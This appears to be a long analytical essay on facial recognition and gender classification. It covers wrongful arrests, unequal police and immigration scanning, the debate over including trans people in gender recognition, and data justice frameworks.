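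The other cases involve similar failures. In at least seven, police put the person the program had picked into a photo lineup, and a witness chose that person. The witness's choice adds much less evidence than it seems to, because the program picked the person for looking like the suspect, and the others in the lineup usually looked less like him. Police arrested Michael Oliver although he had full tattoo sleeves and the suspect did not, and they arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant. In Nijeer Parks's case, they did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

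Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman, sued three Florida police agencies in June 2026 with the ACLU's help. According to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*, his complaint alleges that investigators used a phone to photograph security footage on a computer screen, then ran the photos through a facial recognition program. The program returned him as a "93% match". Such a score measures how similar the program rates two pictures, not the chance that they show the same man. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* says police left out of their warrant application that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, while Dillon lived five hours away.

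More accurate software would probably have prevented many of these arrests, because without the false match the police would have had no reason to suspect that person. Wrongful arrest is the harm that accuracy most clearly reduces. But ordinary detective work would also have prevented most of these arrests, even if the software had not improved.

The ACLU's demands have shifted from equal error rates toward limits on how police use face recognition. Biometric Update's *ACLU seeks to make facial recognition use by police a civil rights* reported that the group's 2021 lawsuit for Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested, asked a court to halt the city's use of the technology until error rates no longer differed materially by race. The settlement instead barred Detroit officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana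 has since enacted a similar rule. The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* asks Maryland police for comparable limits, along with a ban on relying on searches run by outsiders.

### Equal accuracy with unequal use

Even a program that is equally accurate for everyone can harm one group more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police search for people from two groups of the same size, and that the program returns a false match in 0.1% of searches for either group. Each false match falls on a member of the group that police were searching. Police run 10,000 searches for group A and 2,500 for group B:

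- Group A: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false matches
- Group B: 2,500 × 0.001 = 2.5 false matches

An audit would find no bias in the program because its error rate is the same for both groups, but members of group A suffer four times as many mistakes because police search for them four times as often. If the developer halves the error rate, mistakes fall from 10 to 5 in group A and from 2.5 to 1.25 in group B. That spares five people in group A, but the ratio is still four to one. To make the numbers equal, police would have to change whom they search for, or the developer would have to cut the error rate for group A to a quarter of group B's.

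Police use of face scans is unequal in at least one British force. In 2025, South Wales Police officers used phones to scan the faces of 257 adults and 14 children. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected but about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting. They made up 11% of people arrested in the area, so differences in arrests do not seem to explain the gap. The numbers are small, and they don't show why officers chose each person. The force said the figures raised concerns and that it was reviewing its approach.

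The National Physical Laboratory tried to separate the effect of bias in the Cognitec program from the effect of who is searched for. It examined the top wrong candidate in each search at the loose threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for every group, Black women made up 37% of these candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match recent arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can have a larger effect than bias in the program.

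The program's bias still matters. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, Black women were about 1% of those arrested and white men about 69%. So even in the second calculation, Black women wrongly came up about nine times as often as expected from their share of arrests.

### When the match is correct

A program can also be biased by working better on one group. Essex Police asked Cambridge researchers to test its live cameras, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. In the test, 188 actors walked past the cameras in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the system was significantly more likely to recognise Black people on the watchlist than other people on it. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, pointed out that a wanted person who passed the cameras would be more likely to be caught if they were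 Black.

Essex paused the cameras, then resumed using them at a threshold of 55 after a separate laboratory test found no statistically significant racial difference at that setting. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that neither study found disproportionate false identifications. Yet four of the six people whom the system wrongly identified in Chelmsford were Black, in a sample that was a quarter Black. If such mistakes were random with respect to race, at least four of the six people would be Black only about 4% of the time. Still, six mistakes are too few to settle whether the system wrongly identifies Black people disproportionately.

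Immigration enforcement raises a harder problem, because the main complaint is about what officials do after they identify someone. In early 2026 the US government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota in a campaign called Operation Metro Surge. Some used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match.

The Department of Homeland Security disclosed its use of the app in January 2026, and Customs and Border Protection named the Japanese company NEC as its maker, according to PBS's *Department of Homeland Security intensifies surveillance in immigration raids, sweeping in citizens*. Federal records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the app draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) adds that agents have looked up pictures while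 detaining both suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters. The figure of more than 100,000 scans comes from a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago against the department, and beSpacific's *How ICE is using facial recognition in Minnesota* quotes it from the Guardian.

The Star Tribune's *How ICE already knows who Minneapolis protesters are* reports that agents recorded the faces of US citizens in Minneapolis without their consent. Three current and former department officials, who spoke anonymously, said immigration agents were using face recognition and other tools to track citizens who had protested against them. This is good evidence that agents tracked protesters, but not of what happened to the protesters afterwards.

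Advocates draw stronger conclusions. Wessler told Democracy Now! that agents were using the app in ways that were "blatantly illegal", and the ACLU of Wisconsin describes it as a way to build a biometric registry. The reported facts support these claims about the law and about where the practice leads, but do not settle them.

Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, argue that Black migrants face both more surveillance and more mistakes. They cite *Gender Shades* as evidence of the mistakes, but it is weak support because that audit tested gender classifiers, not face recognition. Their argument about surveillance does not depend on that evidence. If agents go to places where they expect to find immigrants and scan whoever is there, Black and Latino citizens may be scanned more often, however well the app works.

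Greater accuracy would help a citizen whom the app confuses with someone the government wants to deport, but it would not help a protester whom agents identify correctly. Whether a correct match also harms an undocumented migrant depends on one's view of deportation, which can't be settled by testing the software. The protester's case is simpler because peaceful protest is legal.

### More accuracy, more scanning

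Greater accuracy may also encourage agencies to scan more people. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, London's Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces in a trial in Croydon and reported one false alert, but had not released its full evaluation. If the figure is right, the trial affected far more people by scanning them than by falsely matching them. Anyone who objects to police checking hundreds of thousands of people against a watchlist would object just as much if there had been no false alerts.

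In January 2026 the government announced a fivefold increase in camera vans, to 50. Good test results make such an expansion easier to defend, although ministers had other reasons for it. If a program makes a tenth as many mistakes per search and police run ten times as many searches, the number of false matches stays the same, while correct matches increase about tenfold. Hassein anticipated that growth in arguing against inclusion.

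The remaining mistakes might also become harder to catch. A less accurate program sometimes returns a person who looks nothing like the suspect, which an officer can see at once. A more accurate one should mostly fail on people who look very alike, whom an officer or witness is also most likely to confuse. This risk is plausible, but the known wrongful arrests cannot confirm it because they are so few and involved different programs.

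Still, abolitionists have to weigh the technology's benefits. The Home Office credits live cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025 of people wanted for crimes including rape and domestic abuse. Some of those people might have gone on to hurt others.

A ban is not close in Britain either. Home Office research in 2025 found that 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to a parliamentary briefing by POST. In a submission to the government's consultation, the legal scholar Asress Gikay argued for regulation instead of a blanket ban or a moratorium (Gikay, 2026). Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent ministers a list of minimum protections for the planned law. As long as police keep searching, people the old program would falsely match are better off with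 the new one, and many of them are Black women, according to the laboratory's figures.

In the United States, more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition. Minneapolis is among them, according to News From The States, but federal agents still used the facial recognition app Mobile Fortify there.

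## Can gender recognition be made to include trans people?

Face recognition always has a definite answer, since two photographs either show the same person or they don't. But a photograph may not show a person's gender. A trans person's gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and strangers may not be able to tell. Some trans people are non-binary, which means neither "man" nor "woman" fully describes them. People whose gender matches the record are cisgender, or cis.

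Reformers have proposed adding trans people to the training data, adding a third category, and letting people correct the result. Os Keyes, who is trans, argues that no version of the technology can include trans people.

### What 58 papers took for granted

*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviews 58 research papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017 in seven leading journals and conferences. About half focused on gender, and the rest used gender recognition to test more general methods of analysing faces. Keyes checked whether each paper relied, explicitly or implicitly, on any of three assumptions. The table gives the percentage that did.

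| Assumption about gender | Papers focused on gender | Other papers | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has only two categories (binary) | 92.9 | 96.7 | 94.8 |
| It cannot change (immutable) | 71.4 | 73.3 | 72.4 |
| Physical features determine it (physiological) | 82.1 | 40.0 | 60.3 |

The first row is the most reliable, because anyone can count the labels a paper used. The second required more interpretation, and Keyes made the judgments alone. One research team wrote of a photograph tagged as female that "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes reasonably concludes that the team had not considered that the person might be trans. Another paper only listed gender alongside age and race as "biological traits", which is weaker evidence that its authors thought gender could never change.

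The lower figures in the table don't mean that the remaining papers took a broader view. Most did not discuss the matter, and some replaced anatomy with other stereotypes, such as the idea that a person with a goatee is unlikely to wear lipstick.

Keyes also examined 12 papers by researchers who had used gender recognition as a tool, mostly to study social media. None mentioned trans people or any limits to how the software defined gender. One compared the software's labels with what Twitter users said about themselves. Of the 2,433 users who described themselves with words such as "wife" or "mom", the software labelled 82% as female. Of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dad", it labelled 86% as male. It therefore contradicted roughly one user in six. Another paper cited the software's average confidence score of 95% as a sign of reliability. The two papers studied different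 users, but the contrast suggests that software may report high confidence even when it often contradicts the people it classifies.

### The argument from self-knowledge

A developer might reply that every program makes mistakes and that trans people are a small part of the population. Keyes answers that errors falling mainly on one group amount to discrimination, and that trans people already face the same errors almost everywhere else.

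The consequences depend on the use. Some of the papers suggested putting gender recognition at bathroom doors and alerting an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender went in. The operator might then demand identification, make the person leave or call the police. Another paper described a hypothetical billboard that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women. Keyes points out that a trans man who sees the billboard switch to dresses as he approaches will know it has classified him as a woman. A Norwegian pizzeria had a similar advertising screen, according to Scientific American's *Can Gender Be Computed?* The screen showed salad to women and meat to men, which customers discovered when the software crashed and displayed its code.

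Those objections would lose force if the error rate fell. Keyes's main argument would not:

1. A gender recognition program assigns someone a gender from outside evidence, such as their face, clothes or hair.
2. A trans person's gender runs contrary to the one that society assigned, so what defines it has to be the person's own knowledge and not anyone's assignment.
3. A program that assigns gender without consent puts the assignment first.
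4. A trans-inclusive program of this kind is therefore "a contradiction in terms".

Adding trans people to the training data changes none of these steps. Keyes acknowledges that researchers have built systems with trans people in the data and, strictly speaking, succeeded.

The third step is the questionable one, because guessing someone's gender is different from overruling them about it. A stranger can correctly guess from a scarf which football team someone supports, even though only the supporter can settle the matter. Similarly, a program could correctly estimate a trans woman's gender, but nobody should treat the estimate as final, because she knows her gender better than the program does.

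Many proposed uses treat the system's classification as final. A bathroom alarm, for example, is useful to its owner only if the camera's classification takes precedence over the visitor's own account of their gender. Keyes's argument is very strong here, and it would hold even if the camera were right 99.9% of the time, because misclassified visitors would still have to prove their gender to a guard.

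Keyes's advice to researchers also suggests that inferring gender is not itself the problem. Someone studying Twitter could look for pronouns in users' profiles, hashtags common among trans women, or the word "enby", an informal term for a non-binary person. The researcher would still be inferring strangers' gender and would sometimes be wrong, but the evidence would be what those people have chosen to say about themselves.

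### Administrative violence

In *Counting the Countless* (2019), published in *Real Life*, Keyes extends the argument to data science in general. The essay borrows the term "administrative violence" from Dean Spade, a legal scholar and trans activist. Spade uses it for the harm done by laws and agencies that "create narrow categories of gender and force people into them" before they can meet their basic needs.

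Keyes gives the example of a trans person who asks a phone company to change the name and gender on an account. The company asks for matching identification. The government will issue it only to someone who is officially trans, and the doctor who can certify this has a list of required symptoms. When the new documents arrive, the person's bank account is still in a name that no longer officially exists. By then, several organisations also have a record that the person is trans.

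Keyes presents Spade as arguing that reforming such a system mostly helps those who need help least. A third gender option on identity cards is useful to people who can afford a new card and can risk coming to the state's attention. It also reinforces the idea that the state decides what gender people are. Keyes sees the same pattern in data science, where the usual response to a complaint about tracking is to track more. If a health insurer sets premiums by monitoring what people buy at supermarkets, customers of a corner shop will seem to eat almost nothing, and the insurer's obvious solution is to put a sensor in the shop.

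The point about who benefits is convincing, but it could equally be a reason to make new identity cards free. The essay gives little evidence for its prediction that reform will strengthen the system. A trans woman whose card says "male" may have to explain herself whenever she shows it, and a corrected card would help her even if it also strengthened the state's authority.

Part of the essay's objection would also apply to asking people their gender. Even if a survey lets everyone answer in their own words, someone must decide whether "bigender" and "nonbinary" belong in the same group before the answers can be counted, and Keyes is right that some meaning is lost. Yet *The Misgendering Machines* relies on survey research for its evidence that trans people face discrimination in work and housing. Keyes does not reject all counting, and ends the essay by calling for a "radical data science"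 in which people control their own data and suffer no penalty for staying out. Keyes describes how to get there as "a thing I'm still working out".

### What trans people have told researchers

For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people by phone, including three who worked in technology. The researchers described possible uses of gender recognition in marketing, security and robotics and asked how the interviewees would feel if a machine got their gender right or wrong. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to the people being classified.

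They disagreed about whether a machine's mistake would hurt more than a person's. Seven thought it would be worse. Some of them said people treat computers as objective, so the mistake would feel like a verdict, and others said you can correct a person but perhaps not a machine. Three expected it to feel the same. The other three thought it would be easier to bear, and one of them said she would conclude that "this machine is stupid".

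The interviews are better evidence of the reasons trans people give than of how common each view is. The researchers recruited participants mainly through Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres, and no participant used the technology during the study.

A larger survey by Oliver Haimson and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 742 US residents about AI in general. According to Thumbwind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), non-binary, trans and disabled people held significantly more negative views than other groups. The idea for the survey came from an earlier study of augmented reality. Haimson recalls in The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI?* that trans participants kept bringing up their doubts about AI unprompted.

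Haimson told the University of Michigan School of Information that people who are wary of AI have often dealt with systems that misidentified, excluded or harmed them. That would explain the result, but a difference in attitudes does not show what caused it. Someone can also distrust AI in general but accept a particular use of gender recognition, or the reverse.

### How commercial services classified trans people

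In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) measured the mistakes that interviewees had to imagine. They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances for words that people use for their own gender, and chose seven of the 24 suggestions. They then collected 350 clear, public Instagram photographs for each word, using the hashtags people had put on their own pictures, and ran all 2,450 through services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

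For each hashtag they calculated the true positive rate, the percentage of its photographs that a service labelled correctly. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0 |
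| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 0 |

(Microsoft's perfect score for #woman may come from a smaller sample, since the published counts show only 100 photographs.)

Amazon's service labelled 134 of the 350 trans men as female. The researchers suspect that the companies had trained their programs on few or no trans people, and on a narrower range of men than of women. That is plausible, although they could not inspect the training data. The zeros in the last column were certain before any testing, because every service offered only two answers and neither could have been right.

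These rates describe products from 2019 and people who chose to tag their photographs as trans. A trans man whom everyone sees as a man may tag his photographs #man, in which case the study counted him in that group. The rates for all trans men and women could therefore be better than those in the table. Even so, the gap of 27 percentage points between #man and #transman is too large to dismiss.

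The captions show what some of the mistakes might mean to people. One trans woman wrote that she had spent an hour getting ready, only for someone in a shop to call her "sir". Three of the four services also labelled her male. A genderqueer user asked people in capital letters not to use "girl" or "she", and every service labelled that user female. But another trans woman, who wrote that she was having a hard day because of distress about her gender, got labels such as "lady" and "girl". Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that such results might be affirming.

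### Adding a third category

The most obvious way to deal with the column of zeros is to let the program answer "non-binary". Suppose that 1% of people are non-binary, and that a new classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In a crowd of 10,000 people, the results would be:

| | Flagged as non-binary | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 90 | 10 | 100 |
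| Men and women | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Everyone | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 people flagged are non-binary, or about 15%. The other 495 are men and women whom the old classifier might have labelled correctly. The same calculation works for other figures. If p is the share of people who are non-binary, s the share of them that the program detects and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then:

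share of flagged people who are non-binary = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

If the program wrongly flagged more than about 0.9% of men and women as non-binary, most of the people it flagged would be men or women. In the 2019 audit, the services misclassified roughly 2% of the people who tagged themselves #man or #woman, even with only two possible labels.

Classifiers are usually judged by overall accuracy, which would also count against the new category. If the program made only the mistakes in the table, it would classify 9,495 of the 10,000 people correctly, or 95%. A program that never output "non-binary" but classified every man and woman correctly would score 99%, so a developer who cared only about overall accuracy would remove the category.

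Detecting 90% of non-binary people is a generous assumption too, because they have no typical appearance. One agender person (someone who has no gender) in the Instagram collection wore a T-shirt that read "not cis". Three services labelled this person male and one female. A developer could train a program on generated pictures, but *Fairness through Feedback* notes that image generators often give non-binary people features such as purple hair, which the program would then learn to treat as signs of being non-binary.

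A third category would be more useful if the operator treated it as a reason to ask people their gender. A false alarm would then mean only that someone had to answer one question, and 495 false alarms might be acceptable. But the ten non-binary people whom the program missed would not be asked. An operator willing to ask 585 people could also consider asking all 10,000.

### Better data about trans people

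Other reformers focus on how developers build these systems. In 2024, Michel Perilo, George Valença and Aldenir Telles published a catalogue of best practices for gender recognition that includes trans and non-binary people. Good practice can prevent careless mistakes, such as labelling by guesswork, but it can't resolve Keyes's objection to the task itself.

In *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems* (2024), Pennisi makes a fuller case for better data. He accepts that many experts see no need for gender recognition, but asks how developers could improve it if they build it anyway. One of his suggestions is to collect photographs of trans people before, during and after hormone treatment, with their consent. Training on these photographs might help a program account for changes in a person's apparent gender. Pennisi thinks a correct classification could give trans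 people some of the joy of being seen as they are, since many people regard computers as objective.

A trans man who is delighted when a machine labels him a man, because machines seem objective, will be hurt for the same reason when it labels him a woman. At the average rates from 2019, machines would label about three in ten trans men as women.

Pennisi cites an experiment that used 38 YouTube videos of people documenting their transitions and reached 82% accuracy. Its aim was to recognise the same person's face throughout transition, not to classify gender. Trans people have a clearer interest in being recognised than in having their gender classified. In 2018 Uber suspended a trans driver because its software could not match her new selfie with an older photograph, and other trans drivers later reported the same problem. Software trained on faces that change during transition might have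 kept them at work.

His other suggestion is to train classifiers on pictures in which people of every gender have long hair, make-up and jewellery, so that the program stops treating these as signs of womanhood. This should help long-haired men, but it could make matters worse for many trans people. A program that ignores hair and make-up has to rely mostly on the shape of the face, which is much harder for a trans woman to change than her hair.

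Collecting the data is also risky. Researchers took images from trans people's YouTube videos without permission for a data set on face recognition and hormone treatment, and the discovery caused an outcry in 2017. One stated aim was to catch people who might use hormones to disguise themselves. A program that can recognise trans people in order to include them could also help a hostile government find them. Scheuerman and colleagues warn developers about this risk and say that no data set can truly include everyone.

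### Letting people correct the machine

*Fairness through Feedback* (2025) proposes to give people the last word. The paper compares gender recognition with ordinary conversation, where someone who gets a stranger's gender wrong can apologise and use the right pronoun from then on. Such mistakes are common. In a survey the paper cites, 59% of non-binary people reported that others misgendered them daily, as did 25% of trans people who identified as men or women. The proposed system would work like this:

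1. The program analyses a photograph of the user's face and displays a label.
2. It asks the user to confirm the label or replace it with "man", "woman" or "non-binary", a list that developers could extend.
3. If the user gives a valid answer, the program adopts it.
4. If five seconds pass without an answer, the program keeps its own label.

Users could also donate their photographs and corrections for training. The system would at first be unable to detect non-binary people, because its training data contain only men and women, but its accuracy might improve as more people took part.

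This meets part of Keyes's argument, since the person's answer overrides the machine's. The paper itself raises the objection that the operator could simply ask the person, and largely accepts it. The correction step makes the system slower and less automatic, which the paper treats as a reasonable tradeoff for respecting people's identities.

But they are comparing the program with gender recognition that nobody can correct. Compared with a form that has three buttons, it adds very little. It saves a tap for users it gets right, and shows everyone else a wrong answer before they can give the right one. At the 2019 rates, about 30 in every 100 trans men would have to reject "woman", compared with two or three in every 100 people tagged #man. The paper acknowledges that putting this burden on marginalised people may itself be unjust. A user who responds too slowly, or who doesn't want to come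 out in front of other people, is left with the program's label.

Letting people correct the system's guess amounts to asking their gender with an answer already filled in. The paper says this would realistically work only on devices such as phones, where asking is just as easy. Correction can't work for cameras that classify passers-by, because the passers-by never see the result.

The paper also offers a simple model of how useful such a system would be over time:

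U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

Here U is usefulness at time t, A is accuracy and L is how incomplete the list of labels has become as the words for gender change. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the incompleteness doubles, usefulness falls by about 44%. Nobody has tested the model, but it supports asking people their gender even more clearly than intended, because a blank text box has no list of labels that could go out of date.

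They also accept that gender recognition should not decide whether someone can use a service or receive an advantage. This rules out a ticket machine like the one in Berlin, and it rules out the check used by Giggle, a women-only app. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, first gained access to Giggle because the software classified her as a woman. A human reviewer later looked at her picture, decided that she was a man and blocked her, and she sued. Better software could not have helped her, because the software had already classified her correctly and the company let a person overrule both it and her on the basis of a photograph.

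### Estimating how people look to others

A company could try to avoid Keyes's argument by claiming only to classify appearance. Clarifai called its category "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", and Amazon states in its documentation that its predictions concern appearance, not identity. A program that only estimates how strangers would see someone does not contradict what that person knows about their own gender, since a trans man can know that he is a man and also that people often take him for a woman.

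Scheuerman and colleagues' 2019 audit compared every answer with the hashtag the person had used for their own gender. If the companies really mean to classify how people appear to others, some of the answers the audit counted as wrong were correct. When Clarifai returned "feminine" for a trans man whom most people would take for a woman, it was wrong about his gender but right about how he appeared.

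As with race, the right labels depend on what the system claims to estimate. They should be people's own answers if it claims to estimate their gender, as Scheuerman and colleagues recommend, and strangers' judgments if it claims to estimate the impression they make. A company that trains on one kind of label and sells the result as the other misdescribes its product. Buyers may not notice, because the services' results are easy to misread. A sample result from IBM's service in the audit has a field called "gender", the value "FEMALE" and a score of 0.9999. A programmer who copies that value into someone's profile is recording an impression as that person's gender.

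Keyes's argument from self-knowledge does not apply to a system that claims only to estimate gender appearance, but some of the other objections do. The billboard that shows dresses to a trans man hurts him whether its designer calls the output "gender" or "gender appearance". Renaming the output also makes no difference at the bathroom door, because the guard still acts on the result.

A complete ban is hardest to justify for voluntary use. One of the men Hamidi and colleagues interviewed said that he used to adjust the angle of his jaw in photographs to look more masculine. Someone like him might want a program that estimates how a picture will come across, and his use of it would be consensual. But he was also one of two interviewees who feared that trans people would start holding themselves to the machine's standards. That is a good reason to be careful with such a program, but it hardly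 justifies forbidding him to use it.

Hamidi and colleagues wrote that they were "not necessarily arguing for the elimination" of gender recognition, and repeated the point in their essay for Scientific American. But their conditions are demanding. Designers should leave gender out where they don't need it, tell people when a system will classify them, let them decline, and let them define their own gender. A hidden camera in a pizzeria certainly could not meet those conditions, and few of the uses described in the research papers could.

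### Leaving gender out

Keyes advises designers to ask whether a product has to involve gender and, if it seems to, whether gender is what they need to know. For example, an advertiser selling make-up needs to find people who wear make-up, and some of them are men.

Airport body scanners show what this approach can achieve. In *Design Justice* (2020), Sasha Costanza-Chock, a non-binary trans scholar of design, describes an American checkpoint where an officer looked at each traveller and pressed a button for male or female. The scanner then compared the traveller's body with what was expected for that sex. Whichever button the officer pressed, the scanner was likely to flag some part of Costanza-Chock's body, and a search followed. Pennisi quotes the psychologist Katherine Rachlin, who recalled that some of her trans patients had panic attacks just thinking about the scanners.

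In March 2022 the US Transportation Security Administration announced new scanner software that would not require officers to choose a traveller's sex, and planned to begin installing it later that year. The announcement shows that the agency no longer considered the choice necessary for finding hidden weapons, though it does not establish that every scanner now works this way. Recognising trans travellers more accurately would have been a much harder way to solve the same problem. Even with the new software, a scanner may still flag a prosthesis or a chest binder, and an officer still has to decide who will carry out the search.

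The University of Colorado Boulder (2019) reported that Scheuerman and his co-authors similarly wanted companies to move away entirely from classifying photographs by gender and instead use specific labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". This goes further than the position Scheuerman had taken with Hamidi and Branham a year earlier.

Such labels are easier to check than gender, and a system can record that a man is wearing lipstick without classifying him as a woman. But people can still infer gender from them. Some existing labels were themselves gendered, such as IBM's "women's shorts" and "muscle man". Even with neutral labels, a shop that learns that a customer has long hair, lipstick and no beard can infer that the customer is a woman and advertise dresses to them.

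## What does data justice ask besides equal accuracy?

A shop that records customers' hair, lipstick and beards without asking them, and uses this information to treat them differently, may never assign anyone a gender. An error rate does little to show whether that treatment is fair. Researchers in data justice, a field that took shape in the 2010s, ask who gets recorded, who benefits, who decides and whether people can refuse.

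### Being counted and being left alone

Linnet Taylor, a data ethics and law researcher at Tilburg University, drew several strands of this research together in 2017. She defined data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a guide for software developers, presents her framework as three pillars with two parts each. The last column of the table applies them to the Berlin ticket machine.

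| Pillar | One part | The other part | In Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Access to representation | Informational privacy | Count women when studying who can afford the fares, but don't analyse a woman's face because she wants a ticket |
| Engagement with technology | A share in the benefits of data | Freedom to choose one's technology | Give the discount to women who avoid the camera too |
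| Non-discrimination | Ability to challenge bias | Prevention of discrimination | Make the machine about equally accurate for all groups, and let passengers dispute its answer |

Equal accuracy appears only in the last row, and it is only part of that row.

Taylor arrived at the framework through a disagreement between two groups of researchers, which she describes in the interview *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019). Researchers who studied development welcomed the new data from mobile phones in poorer countries. Many people there had no birth registration, land title or bank account, and a government can't easily serve people it has never counted. Researchers who studied surveillance warned that the same data would let governments and companies control the poor. Taylor thinks both groups had a point. In her view, using such data to count people better is a form of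 surveillance, and surveillance usually ends up serving control, though it doesn't have to. She also warns against a double standard: people in rich countries resent American intelligence agencies for collecting their data but assume that collecting data about the poor is harmless.

Her first pillar therefore contains two rights that can conflict: the right to be seen and counted, and the right to be left alone. Much of the dispute between reformers and abolitionists is a conflict between these two rights. Buolamwini and Gebru complained that test collections contained too few darker-skinned women, while Hassein wanted Black people to stay out of face recognition data.

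Taylor proposes that people should be visible when this is reasonable under the social contract and benefits them, but not merely because a company can profit from their data. The rule works well in clear cases. A dark-skinned patient benefits if collections of skin cancer photographs include people like her, and a peaceful protester gains nothing from being in a police photo gallery. The rule is less helpful when the same record can do both good and harm. One government might use a register of trans people to plan health care, and the next might use it to find them. Taylor also asks who gets to decide how people become visible, which matters a lot in such cases.

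Taylor applies similar reasoning to demographic inference. Some researchers say they can tell people's gender from the movements of their phones, or identify undocumented workers. Taylor asks whether they have checked their guesses against the truth. She also wants them to acknowledge what is likely to happen next, since most of what governments do after identifying undocumented people does not benefit them. Even a perfectly accurate method could fail to meet this second demand.

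Under the second pillar, Taylor argues that schools and police should not require people to contact them through WhatsApp or Facebook, because people cannot choose another school system or police force and the companies would profit from their data. The Berlin campaign does fairly well by this standard because, although BVG is a public company, anyone who disliked the camera at Alexanderplatz could buy the same ticket from an ordinary machine.

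### Six pillars instead of three

In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), Leslie, Katell and colleagues consider Taylor's framework valuable but too narrow. Their literature review for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drew on 12 partner organisations, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Os Keyes sat on its advisory board.

They object that being free to adopt a technology or opt out of it is rather passive, because it doesn't include helping to decide what gets built. They also think Taylor starts from new technology and then asks how to make it fair, whereas they would start from older injustices, such as racism and colonial rule, that shape which data people collect in the first place. Their six pillars suggest these questions about a race or gender classifier:

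- **Power:** Who gains control over whom, and how can people push back?
- **Equity:** Should anyone collect these data at all?
- **Access:** Do the people affected have the means to benefit?
- **Identity:** Who chose the categories, and whom do they leave out?
- **Participation:** Can the people affected shape the decision, or refuse?
- **Knowledge:** Whose experience counts as expertise?

The equity pillar is furthest from the usual concern with accuracy. According to the review, "a perfectly engineered system employed by an oppressive regime" can make injustice worse, so developers should ask whether to collect data before asking how to collect it well.

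Under the power pillar, Leslie and colleagues distinguish the power to make people do something from the power to set the options people choose among, which political scientists call agenda-setting power. If a company asks trans people whether its gender classifier should have three categories or five, it is using agenda-setting power, because either answer leaves the classifier in place.

The identity pillar contains two demands, one that seems to call for fewer official categories and one that seems to call for more. The first is that developers question categories such as male and female, or white and non-white, which suit dominant groups and which designers easily mistake for facts of nature. The second is that developers resist erasure, which happens when a system has no place for an identity that people claim. For example, a form with only two genders erases non-binary people, and the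 label "non-white" hides the differences between several minorities. Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, similarly want researchers to rethink binary categories and to collect missing data about underrepresented people.

The two demands are compatible if people describe themselves. A survey with a blank box accepts every answer and imposes no category. A classifier can't satisfy both. Its developer can lengthen the list of genders to leave out fewer people, but the program will still impose a gender from that list on each face.

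The review offers its pillars as guides to reflection and does not rank them. If a system would widen access to a service but impose a category on its users, a developer cannot tell from the pillars which matters more.

### Hoffmann on the terms of inclusion

Anna Lauren Hoffmann, an information scholar at the University of Washington, doubts that including more people makes data systems more just. Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, examines how companies and researchers talk about inclusion. She argues that a company promising a more inclusive product admits that the old version did harm, but offers a better version of the same product as the remedy. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft announced that its program had improved at recognising gender across skin tones, and IBM released a large, balanced collection of faces. Both companies responded to the complaint about errors without having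 to explain why anyone should sell gender classification. Hoffmann sees "a near total absence of the word 'no'" in discussions of data ethics.

The company also continues to decide whom it recognises and on what terms. In 2016 the dating app Tinder added more gender options after reports that people were harassing its trans users, and advertised the change with the slogan "#AllTypesAllSwipes". Hoffmann focuses on the word "types" because, to be included, users had to fit a type that the software could process, and anyone who disliked those terms could only stay off the app.

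Tinder then invited everyone to celebrate its more inclusive community. Hoffmann objects that Tinder was asking people to applaud it for partly repairing harm it had helped cause. The company also gets good publicity, more detailed data for advertising and an argument against regulation.

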